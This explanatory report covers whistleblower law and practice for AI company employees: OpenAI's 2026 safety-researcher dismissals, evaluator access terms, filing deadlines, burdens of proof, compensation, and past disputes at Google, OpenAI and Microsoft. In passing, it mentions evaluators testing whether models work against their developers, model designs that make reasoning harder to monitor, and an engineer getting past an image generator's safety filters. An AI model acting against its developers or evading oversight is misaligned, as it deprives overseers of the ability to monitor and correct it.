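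The written rules also matter. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say it was still writing some of them during the Hugging Face investigation. A dated policy that banned Signal before Korbak used it would support OpenAI, while a message from his manager telling him to reach METR by whatever means worked would support Korbak. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that visitors in that summer's monitoring exercise had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Those strict terms applied to the visitors but may not have covered how OpenAI's own staff should communicate with outsiders, so they don't settle the matter.

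OpenAI's treatment of other employees would also be relevant. If many of them used Signal with outside researchers but only three outspoken safety researchers lost their jobs, the company would have to explain the difference. If it had dismissed people in other departments for the same thing, its explanation would be more believable. In either case, the researchers would have to show that their protected reports contributed to the decision, which the next section covers.

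### What clear rules would contain

Clear rules would let an employee know, before she sends a message, whether she could lose her job for it. They would list the outside organisations, the staff who may speak to them, the forbidden subjects, and the apps and devices to use. She would also need a named person who can approve unusual requests quickly, since a week's delay may be too long for an investigation.

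The rules should explain what happens after an honest mistake. A warning might be enough for someone who uses the wrong app, with dismissal reserved for deliberate leaks. The rules should also state that they don't limit reports to the authorities. Otherwise an employee might think she needs approval to write to the Attorney General.

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published some rules for the evaluators they were bringing inside. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo Research, whose terms are among the most detailed.

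| Question | OpenAI and Apollo | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may evaluators talk to? | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others after telling OpenAI | Employees generally, it appears |
| What is off limits? | Anything OpenAI withholds because sharing is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
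| Which channels? | OpenAI devices, with records of formal conversations; no internal Slack | Company hardware and internal tools; any rule on personal phones is not public |
| May evaluators publish what staff tell them? | Only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Yes, subject to narrow redactions |
| May staff speak in private? | Unclear | Unclear; METR has proposed private interviews |
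| What happens after an honest mistake? | A general promise to be forgiving | Unclear |

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's rules are easier for an employee to follow. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and that METR can publicly question any redactions. These terms apply only to METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks for Anthropic, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

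The ban on sharing model architecture could still matter a great deal. The dismissed OpenAI researchers worried about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could presumably tell METR that monitoring had become less reliable, but she couldn't explain the design that caused it. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting one or two evaluators see its designs under stricter conditions.

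### OpenAI's rules

On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Many safety researchers said the agreements fell well short of his promise. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and said it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

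The approved list is the main difficulty for an employee who wants to raise a concern. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The employee therefore can't be sure of speaking to Apollo without OpenAI finding out. Assessors may ask to speak to more people, but a request for a particular engineer could reveal who has been talking.

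The rule on publication creates a similar risk. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the public from rumours and OpenAI from false accusations. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that someone has disclosed the fact, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who.

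Apollo did win the right to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and to describe how the refusal affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. The right is useful to readers of Apollo's reports, but it doesn't protect the employee who spoke.

The evaluators may also have no mandate to examine an employee's concern. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo is examining whether models work against their developers, and Transluce is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. A policy manager who believes executives skipped a promised safety test would have to hope one of the evaluators could fit her report into its work.

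OpenAI and Apollo Research were still disputing the scope of Apollo's access in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of withholding access it had promised and of reducing the scope of the evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

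OpenAI has written rules for its evaluators, but it doesn't appear to have published the general guide for staff that the dismissed researchers asked for. In a post on X quoted by The Hans India, Wang said she feared employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

An employee who wants to speak to an evaluator can reduce her risk by getting written approval for the specific person, subject and channel. If she doesn't want the company to know about her concern, she would be safer taking it to a lawyer than to an evaluator working inside OpenAI, and then, if it qualifies, to a legally designated authority.

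## Contesting a dismissal: deadlines, proof and compensation

An employee who believes her company dismissed her for a protected disclosure has to file a claim on time and in the right place, and show that her report contributed to the decision. Under the main American whistleblower laws, the company then has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### Recording the disclosure

A dismissed employee's best evidence is usually a dated message to a recipient named in the statute. A court will ask what she reported, so vague wording weakens her case. If an evaluator wrote only that she was "uneasy about the launch", her company can deny that she reported a danger or a violation. The company would struggle to deny this if she had written that a named safeguard failed on 12 May and that the published safety framework forbids release in that condition. After raising a concern in a meeting,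 she can repeat it in a short email to her manager.

An employee may lose access to her work accounts within minutes of her dismissal, so she needs her own record of dates, names and conversations. The record should leave out company files and technical secrets, because copying them could give the company a separate reason to dismiss or sue her. California employers must let former staff inspect or copy their personnel records within 30 days of a written request. In Britain and the EU, data protection law lets her ask for the personal data the company holds on her, which can include managers' emails about her.

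### Finding the deadline

| Law | Deadline | Where the claim starts | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Three years to sue; one year to complain to the state Labor Commissioner | State court or Labor Commissioner | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, early court orders |
| SB 53 | Not stated; probably the same | State court or, probably, Labor Commissioner | Legal fees, early court orders and probably damages |
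| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 days | Labor Department; federal court if there is no final decision after 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, other losses, legal fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as proposed | Apparently 90 days to complain; usually six years for a later lawsuit | As for Sarbanes-Oxley | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, other losses, legal fees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Depends on the country: generally three weeks in Germany and 12 months in France | National court | Full compensation and interim relief under national law |
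| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Three months, due to become six; seven days for interim relief | Employment tribunal, usually after contacting the conciliation service Acas | Compensation without a cap; reinstatement is possible but rare |

Under federal law, the filing period usually starts when the company tells an employee of its decision, not on her last day at work. If it told her on 1 October 2026, she would have until 30 March 2027 to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, but until October 2029 to sue under section 1102.5. OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers on that date, so the lack of a known lawsuit by December is weak evidence that they won't sue.

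The time limit for filing a claim keeps running during negotiations unless the company agrees in writing to pause it. An employee who signs a general release in return for severance pay may give up her claim, so she should see a lawyer before she signs.

Under the US Senate's text of the proposed federal act, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. The bill borrows the procedure for these complaints from an aviation safety law, which allows only 90 days to file. It allows six years for the lawsuit itself, or up to ten if she learns the important facts late. Gitau and colleagues list these longer limits without mentioning the 90-day deadline, so a worker who relied on their account and waited a year could lose her claim.

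Other American laws set their own deadlines. An employee of a federal contractor has three years to complain to an inspector general under section 4712, and New York's section 740 allows two years to sue. Dodd-Frank generally allows six years and lets an employee sue directly in federal court, where she can claim double back pay.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 2025 extends the three-month limit to six months, but the government said the change would not start before October 2026. Anyone dismissed around then is safer working to the three-month limit until a lawyer confirms that the longer one applies.

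### Choosing the forum

Sarbanes-Oxley complaints go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article for employers by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey, describes the process. An investigator checks that the complaint meets the basic requirements, asks the employer for its account and lets the employee rebut it. The investigator may then interview witnesses, and OSHA sometimes tries mediation. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the employee has 30 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.

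OSHA had 114 people working on whistleblower complaints in 2025, down from 145 in 2023, while the number of complaints it took on rose to 3,352. In its 2027 budget, the White House proposed moving most of this work to a civil rights office. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* reports that Sarbanes-Oxley is among the laws affected and that 38 of the 114 staff would move. A reorganisation could slow investigations further. Once the 180 days have passed, an employee with a strong case and a lawyer may do better to go to federal court, where she can have a jury.

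If an employee's contract has an arbitration clause, her Californian claim may never reach a court. Federal law usually lets the company enforce the clause against claims under section 1102.5 and probably under SB 53. An arbitrator can generally award what a court could, but the hearing is private and she can rarely appeal. She can still complain to the Labor Commissioner, because her contract does not bind the Commissioner.

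Sarbanes-Oxley forbids employers to enforce arbitration clauses that the employee signed before the dispute, and the proposed federal act would do the same. Federal appeals courts have held that Dodd-Frank doesn't, so a researcher at a private developer might have to claim double back pay in private arbitration. In the EU and Britain, an employment contract generally can't take away her right to go to a court or tribunal.

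### Showing the link

For decades, American courts have often tested retaliation claims with a method from a discrimination case, *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The employee first presents facts that suggest retaliation, such as a dismissal soon after a report. The employer then gives a lawful reason for its action, and the employee has to prove that this reason is a pretext.

Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG Architectural Finishes, lost under that method. He had complained to the company's ethics hotline that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that a retailer would have to sell it cheaply and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. PPG stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him. Months later, after the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended it, PPG dismissed Lawson for poor performance. He had missed sales targets,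 and a federal judge ruled that he had too little evidence that this reason was a pretext.

The judge had used the wrong test. Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court that section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets the rules for claims under section 1102.5. They have two steps:

1. The employee must show by a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal.
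2. The employer must then show by *clear and convincing evidence* that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". In California this means that the claim must be highly probable.

The old method assumes that the employer had one true reason. Under section 1102.6, an employee can win even if the employer also had a genuine complaint about her. For example, an evaluator has delivered two reports late and warned the Attorney General, and both have annoyed her manager. She probably could not prove that the lateness was a pretext, because it did bother him, but she could prove that the warning contributed to her dismissal. Her company would then have to show that it would have dismissed her for the two late reports alone. If it has kept other evaluators with worse records, it will probably fail to show this.

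The text of SB 53 printed by FindLaw uses almost the same words for claims brought under it. A covered employee who reports a lawful but catastrophic danger therefore has the same burden of proof as one who reports a crime.

A dismissed employee can rarely prove what her managers were thinking, so she has to rely on circumstantial evidence. It helps if she was dismissed soon after her report, or if she had a good performance review shortly before the report and a bad one shortly after it. She also needs evidence that someone who influenced the decision knew about her report. That is hard to find if she reported anonymously, unless the company had worked out who she was.

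California's SB 497 makes the first step easier by having courts presume retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report protected under section 1102.5. The company can rebut the presumption. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a different chapter of the Labor Code, so it is unclear whether the presumption also covers someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a 90-day presumption to the federal bill.

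### How much the report must have contributed

Federal courts disagree about what a contributing factor is, and Trevor Murray's case shows how much that can matter. Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports, which would have broken SEC rules. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint, although the supervisor had recently given him a strong review. Murray sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, whose test has the same two steps as California's, and a jury awarded him $903,300.

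An appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury hadn't been required to find that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC, 601 U.S. ___ (2024)* (2024), the court held that an employee who was treated worse because of her report need not prove that her employer bore her ill will. The court added that Congress had deliberately chosen a test that favours employees.

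The same appeals court, the Second Circuit, then threw out the verdict again in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. Two of the three appeals judges held that the report must actually help to cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower. The report has affected how the dismissal happened, but it may not have helped to cause it.

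In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to settle the question, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. The stricter reading binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The federal appeals court that covers California has used the broader wording, which Kruger quoted in *Lawson*. An AI researcher in San Francisco therefore starts from a better position than a colleague in New York. The difference may be small in practice, since few jurors who think a report "tended to affect" a dismissal will believe it contributed nothing.

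### Answering the company's reason

If the employer succeeds at the second step, the employee gets nothing, even if her report clearly contributed to the dismissal. A California appeal court confirmed this for section 1102.5 in *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024). In *Murray*, the Supreme Court asked what the employer would have done to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report, so it isn't enough for the company to show that it *could* have dismissed her.

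Confidentiality is likely to cause the hardest disputes at AI companies. Suppose an engineer sends the results of a failed test to the Attorney General, and her company dismisses her for disclosing confidential information. That disclosure is her protected report, so the company's reason isn't independent of it. If she also sent the results to a friend at a safety nonprofit, the company has an independent reason. She would then need to show that the company usually gives only a warning for such a lapse, or that it didn't object to her telling the friend until it learned of her report to the Attorney General.

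A company's own records can weaken its defence. If managers first mentioned an employee's alleged misconduct after her report, or gave one reason when they dismissed her and another in court, a jury may doubt that they would have dismissed her without the report. Written rules and consistent punishment can help an honest employer show that it would have.

### The different burdens in the EU and Britain

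Under Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation. The employer then has to prove that it had justified grounds. If a tester in Paris writes to the AI Office in March and loses her job in September, she can rely on those two facts, while a tester in California would need more evidence because six months have passed.

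British law is less generous, because a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for it. An employee dismissed mainly for lateness and partly for her report would lose that claim in London, though she might win in San Francisco. For lesser harm, such as a cut bonus, the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer.

### Keeping the job during the case

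A final judgment can take years, and by then a safety researcher's knowledge may be out of date. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order, which could put her back in her job. She needs to show "reasonable cause" to believe that the company retaliated, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force even if the company appeals, but it does not stop the company from disciplining her for something unrelated. According to LawAI, similar orders are available for Section 1102.5 claims.

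Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add interim orders to the federal bill, which they say gives relief only after a worker wins. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because the aviation procedure that the bill borrows already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement before any hearing if its investigation supports the worker. The worker would still have to wait for the investigation.

In Britain, a dismissed employee has seven days to ask for interim relief, so she needs a lawyer almost at once. If the tribunal thinks she is likely to win, it can make the company take her back or keep paying her until the full hearing.

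### What a successful claim is worth

A hypothetical researcher earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million in unvested equity, vesting evenly over the next four years. Her company dismisses her in retaliation, and she is out of work for 18 months. Her lost salary is $450,000, or $900,000 if the statute doubles it. Another $750,000 of her equity would have vested in those 18 months. The table shows what she would receive before interest and legal fees, depending on how a court treats the equity.

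| Treatment of the equity | Ordinary back pay | Double back pay |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| $750,000 counted as damages, not doubled | $1.2 million | $1.65 million |
| $750,000 counted as back pay | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| All $2 million counted as damages, not doubled | $2.45 million | $2.9 million |

This researcher would get more from ordinary back pay plus 18 months of equity than from double back pay without equity. Reinstatement could be worth more than either, because her remaining $1.25 million in equity would start vesting again.

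The law on unvested equity is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues think the proposed act would probably let a court include it in her compensation, but they note that courts have called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a California court held that stock options are not "wages". This makes it harder to treat equity as back pay, although a court can still award damages for losses that aren't wages. The company would probably also argue that her equity plan cancels unvested shares when employment ends. She could answer that her employment ended only because the company broke the law.

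A private developer's shares are also hard to value because they have no daily market price. Shares worth $2 million on the day of dismissal could be worth three times as much at trial, or very little. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the bill's definition of back pay. They cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic's engineers was about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. For staff paid like that, a remedy based only on salary would leave out about half of what they lost.

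LawAI notes that California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a large developer, the retaliation penalty is a weaker deterrent than damages, legal fees and the evidence that a trial would make public.

### How often complaints succeed

No official figures exist for AI cases, and no court appears to have ruled on a retaliation claim under SB 53. The nearest substitute is OSHA's data on federal whistleblower complaints. Between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, OSHA closed 19,003 complaints under all the statutes it enforces, including 803 under Sarbanes-Oxley.

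| Outcome | Sarbanes-Oxley complaints | Share | Share under all statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1% | 1% |
| Settled | 156 | 19% | 24% |
| Employee moved the case to federal court | 89 | 11% | 2% |
| Employee withdrew | 83 | 10% | 16% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58% | 57% |

About one in five Sarbanes-Oxley complaints therefore ended in a finding for the employee or a settlement. The latest year on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page in May 2026 was still 2023, but outcomes have been stable for a long time. Safety News Alert reports that OSHA also dismissed 58% of complaints under all its statutes between 2005 and 2014.

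The 1% figure makes the odds look worse than they are, because employers have good reason to settle strong cases before OSHA decides them. Some of the best-funded employees also take their cases to federal court, and OSHA's table doesn't show the outcomes of those cases. But OSHA counts every settlement as a positive outcome, and some may have paid very little.

AI staff may do better than these averages. They can often afford a lawyer, their losses are large enough to attract one, and much of their work leaves a written record. A developer that depends on public trust may also prefer to settle. Well-paid employees can receive large awards. EHS Daily Advisor reports that OSHA ordered the bank Wells Fargo to pay a dismissed senior manager more than $22 million under Sarbanes-Oxley, though an employer can contest such an order.

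There are also reasons to expect worse results. Many safety concerns involve no fraud, and several developers are private companies, which Sarbanes-Oxley generally doesn't cover. OSHA would dismiss those complaints without examining why the employee lost her job. SB 53 avoids both problems, but nobody knows how judges will interpret its definitions. AI companies can afford to litigate for years, and their strict secrecy rules give them more ways to find fault with someone who has talked about her work.

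### The cost of a long case

American Banker's *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst* reports that Murray had asked for at least $3 million. After the verdict, the trial judge urged both sides to settle and warned of long delays from appeals and a possible retrial. The delays came as she predicted. By the time the second appeal went against him in 2025, Murray stood to lose both the verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills, almost twice what the jury had awarded him (Insurance Journal, 2025).

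Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* shows that a judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026 and that the case settled three weeks later. Murray had filed his first lawsuit in 2012, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026), so he had spent 14 years on it. Few cases go to the Supreme Court as his did, but he still had no secure award eight years after persuading a jury.

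Section 1102.5, SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley all allow a court to make the company pay a winning employee's legal fees, but that doesn't help her pay them during the case. Some lawyers instead take a share of the award, often between a third and 40%. If the researcher in the example won only $450,000 and paid 40% of it, she would keep $270,000, less than a year's salary. In a British employment tribunal, each side usually pays its own costs whoever wins.

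### Staff on visas

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, such as the H-1B for skilled workers or the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability. When the job ends, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. A claim under Sarbanes-Oxley takes at least 180 days to reach federal court.

Leaving the country does not end a retaliation claim, but it makes reinstatement harder and may weaken her position in settlement talks. A temporary order under SB 53 could help if it came within the 60 days, although a state judge can't extend a federal visa. She should speak to both an immigration lawyer and an employment lawyer, ideally before she makes the report. If she already has another job offer or a pending green card application, she may have options she doesn't know about.

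### Where to find help

AIWI, the Berlin support group, runs several services for AI staff. Gitau and colleagues, whose analysis AIWI co-published, describe three:

- The Contact Hub puts people in touch with specialised lawyers, some of whom work for free.
- Defense Grants for AI Whistleblowers help with costs.
- Third Opinion lets staff put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information.

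Third Opinion is most useful before an employee reports a concern. If an outside biosecurity expert agrees that a certain kind of test result would be alarming, she can more easily show later that she had reasonable cause for her belief.

Other organisations help whistleblowers from any industry. Whistleblower Aid, an American nonprofit, gives free legal help, and The Signals Network supports people who expose wrongdoing at technology companies. In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free advice line. EU countries must make free and independent advice on whistleblower rights available to the public.

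California's Labor Commissioner investigates retaliation complaints free of charge, and an employee can file one without a lawyer. But the Commissioner represents the state and can't advise her on whether to accept a settlement. She needs her own lawyer for that, preferably one who usually represents employees, because a firm that works for AI developers may have a conflict of interest.

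## Judging whether management backs its staff

Courts decide whether a dismissal was legal, but an employee considering raising a concern also wants to know how her managers will probably react. Her best evidence is how they treated other people in past disputes, although outsiders see only part of what happened. Company statements don't help her much, because nearly every developer claims to welcome concerns.

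### A test based on conduct

Managers who back an employee do four things that she, and sometimes outsiders, can observe:

1. Someone with authority answers her concern on its merits.
2. She keeps her role and her access to systems, meetings and computing power.
3. The company tells her in writing which outsiders she may talk to, and about what.
4. If the company dismisses her, someone independent of the managers involved reviews the decision.

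Management can answer a concern without agreeing with it, but the answer has to address the specific problem, which a general statement like "We take safety seriously" doesn't do. If a tester warns that a safeguard fails and her director explains in writing why he thinks last week's fix solved the problem, he has answered her, even if he is wrong.

The second condition takes months to check, because managers can reduce an employee's access gradually. The dispute over the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI shows why the third condition is useful, since OpenAI and the researchers disagree about which outside contacts the company had allowed.

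Independent review is the rarest of the four, and employers in the United States generally have no duty to arrange one. The reviewer could be an outside lawyer who reports to the board and hears both sides. Other staff would need a confidential way to talk to the reviewer. Employees had no such way to give information to the investigators OpenAI's board hired to examine Sam Altman's conduct after briefly removing him in 2023, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 it had dismissed the three researchers after "a thorough investigation". OpenAI has not said that anyone independent reviewed the result.

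A company that fails this test hasn't necessarily retaliated. An employee can raise a valid concern and also harass a colleague, and the company may be right to dismiss her for the harassment.

### Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 and 2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied harms such as bias in AI systems. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they learn from internet text. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She said she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, which included telling her who had reviewed the paper. She also sent colleagues an email that criticised the company's record on diversity.

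On 2 December 2020 Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited the email. She says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature reviews.

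Dean's criticism partly addressed the paper's merits, but authors can usually fix a gap in a literature review by adding references, so the criticism doesn't explain why Google asked her to withdraw the paper. The paper later passed peer review at a conference, and its authors presented it in March 2021.

Gebru's direct manager, Samy Bengio, publicly supported her and said the decision had stunned him. He left Google a few months later. An employee can therefore lose her job even with her manager's backing, if more senior people make the decision without him.

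Mitchell used an automated script to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity, and about Gebru's dismissal.

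Google had a stronger case against Mitchell than against Gebru, because a company can usually dismiss someone for taking files, whatever her reason. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had promised to review how Gebru left. Google finished that review in the week it dismissed Mitchell. It kept the findings private and announced new procedures for sensitive departures, but did not reinstate either woman.

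### OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of its researchers, wrote an internal memo that year arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said some of OpenAI's leaders told him the memo was helpful. He said he sent it to board members after a serious security incident, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so.

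OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking a document to three outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive from the document and that such sharing was normal. He also says the company told him that it dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

thezvi finds Aschenbrenner's claim of pretext credible, and notes that OpenAI told him exactly which action had cost him his job. That at least allowed him to answer the accusation in public. The written warning would be the best evidence in his favour, if it says what he remembers. A company that punishes an employee for taking a security problem to its own board is not backing its staff, even if it later finds a good reason to dismiss him.

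OpenAI reportedly dismissed a second member of the team, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time and for the same alleged reason. The dismissals are consistent with either a real leak or a crackdown on the team, and no public document shows which it was.

Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned the following month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get computing power. According to Transformer, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across other research groups.

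OpenAI did not fire Leike, but if his account is right, it failed the second condition by withholding the computing power his team needed. An employee in that position has no dismissal to contest and may not have suffered retaliation either, since managers may simply have wanted the computing power for products.

### Shane Jones at Microsoft, 2023 and 2024

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, found what he believed was a way past the safety filters of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft also used. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He heard nothing useful back, so he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He says Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did.

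In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, the company's image tool. He said it produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to harmless requests, and he asked the board for an independent investigation.

Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and recommended its internal channels. It disputed that his technique got past the filters in its own products. After CNBC reported his complaint, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts in the story. This addressed part of his complaint, but it came after the press had asked questions and three months after his first report.

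Jones still worked at Microsoft when he wrote to the Commission. He had embarrassed the company in front of Congress and a regulator, so the fact that he kept his job is evidence in Microsoft's favour, even allowing for the lawyers' demand. But testing image generators was not his job, so Microsoft could ignore him more easily than it could ignore the head of a safety team, and perhaps had less reason to get rid of him.

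### The OpenAI executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, according to The Wall Street Journal. She had also warned that the company's measures against child sexual exploitation were too weak. OpenAI says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

A company can't ignore a discrimination complaint just because the person accused has also raised a safety concern. Outsiders can't weigh the complaint because they don't know what the colleague alleged or who investigated it. An independent review would help more here than in any of the other disputes. A reviewer could read the complaint, interview the people involved and say whether the evidence supported dismissal, without publishing private details. OpenAI has not announced such a review. Sayidali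 and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation in such a case itself sends a message to everyone still at the company.

The table applies the test to all five people.

| Person | Concern answered on its merits | Kept role and access | Outside contact permitted in writing | Independent review of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Partly | No | No; Google told her to withdraw the paper | None known |
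| Mitchell | No public answer | No | Not at issue | None known |
| Aschenbrenner | Disputed | No | Disputed | None known |
| Jones | Partly, after press coverage | Yes, when last reported | No; he says lawyers had him delete his letter | No dismissal known |
| OpenAI executive | Unknown | No | Not at issue | None known |

### What policy and economics researchers may publish

Policy and economics researchers quarrel with management more often over papers than over releases. A few weeks after Gebru left Google, Reuters reported that the company had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and that, in at least three cases, managers had asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light.

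Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but said the constraints had become too much for him. The company disbanded his team when he left.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish economic research on the harm AI might do, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left a few months earlier, told colleagues in a parting message that his team felt a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a staff memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects, because it is putting AI into the world. OpenAI also said it had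 widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

Kwon did give a reason, so OpenAI meets the first condition better here than in most of the other disputes. But an economist can't build a solution to unemployment, and if a company publishes only its favourable findings, its research will mislead people who rely on it. OpenAI still publishes some unfavourable results, such as its November 2026 research on how hard its models are to supervise.

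Google DeepMind's limits on publishing seem to have more to do with competition. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One person told the newspaper that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. But someone close to the company said it doesn't block papers on security flaws.

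An employer pays for this research and is entitled to decide what appears under its name. A researcher can still expect written criteria for that decision, a reason when the company refuses, and permission to publish her conclusions elsewhere if they contain no secrets. Without these, she can't tell a commercial decision from censorship.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

In autumn 2026 some of Google DeepMind's British staff discovered that their contracts barred them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and says nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work and posted the clause on X on the 21st. The same day Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had also resigned over military contracts, told the BBC about the ban.

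Dozens of staff then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce it against people who leave. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google has since removed the lifetime restriction for new hires but has not said whether it will amend existing contracts.

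Google apparently did nothing when Kirsch used the formal route, but acted nine days after the clause became public. OpenAI dropped its exit terms in 2024 within days of press reports. Both companies changed their rules in response to publicity, and both left some people relying on the company's promise not to enforce a clause they had signed.

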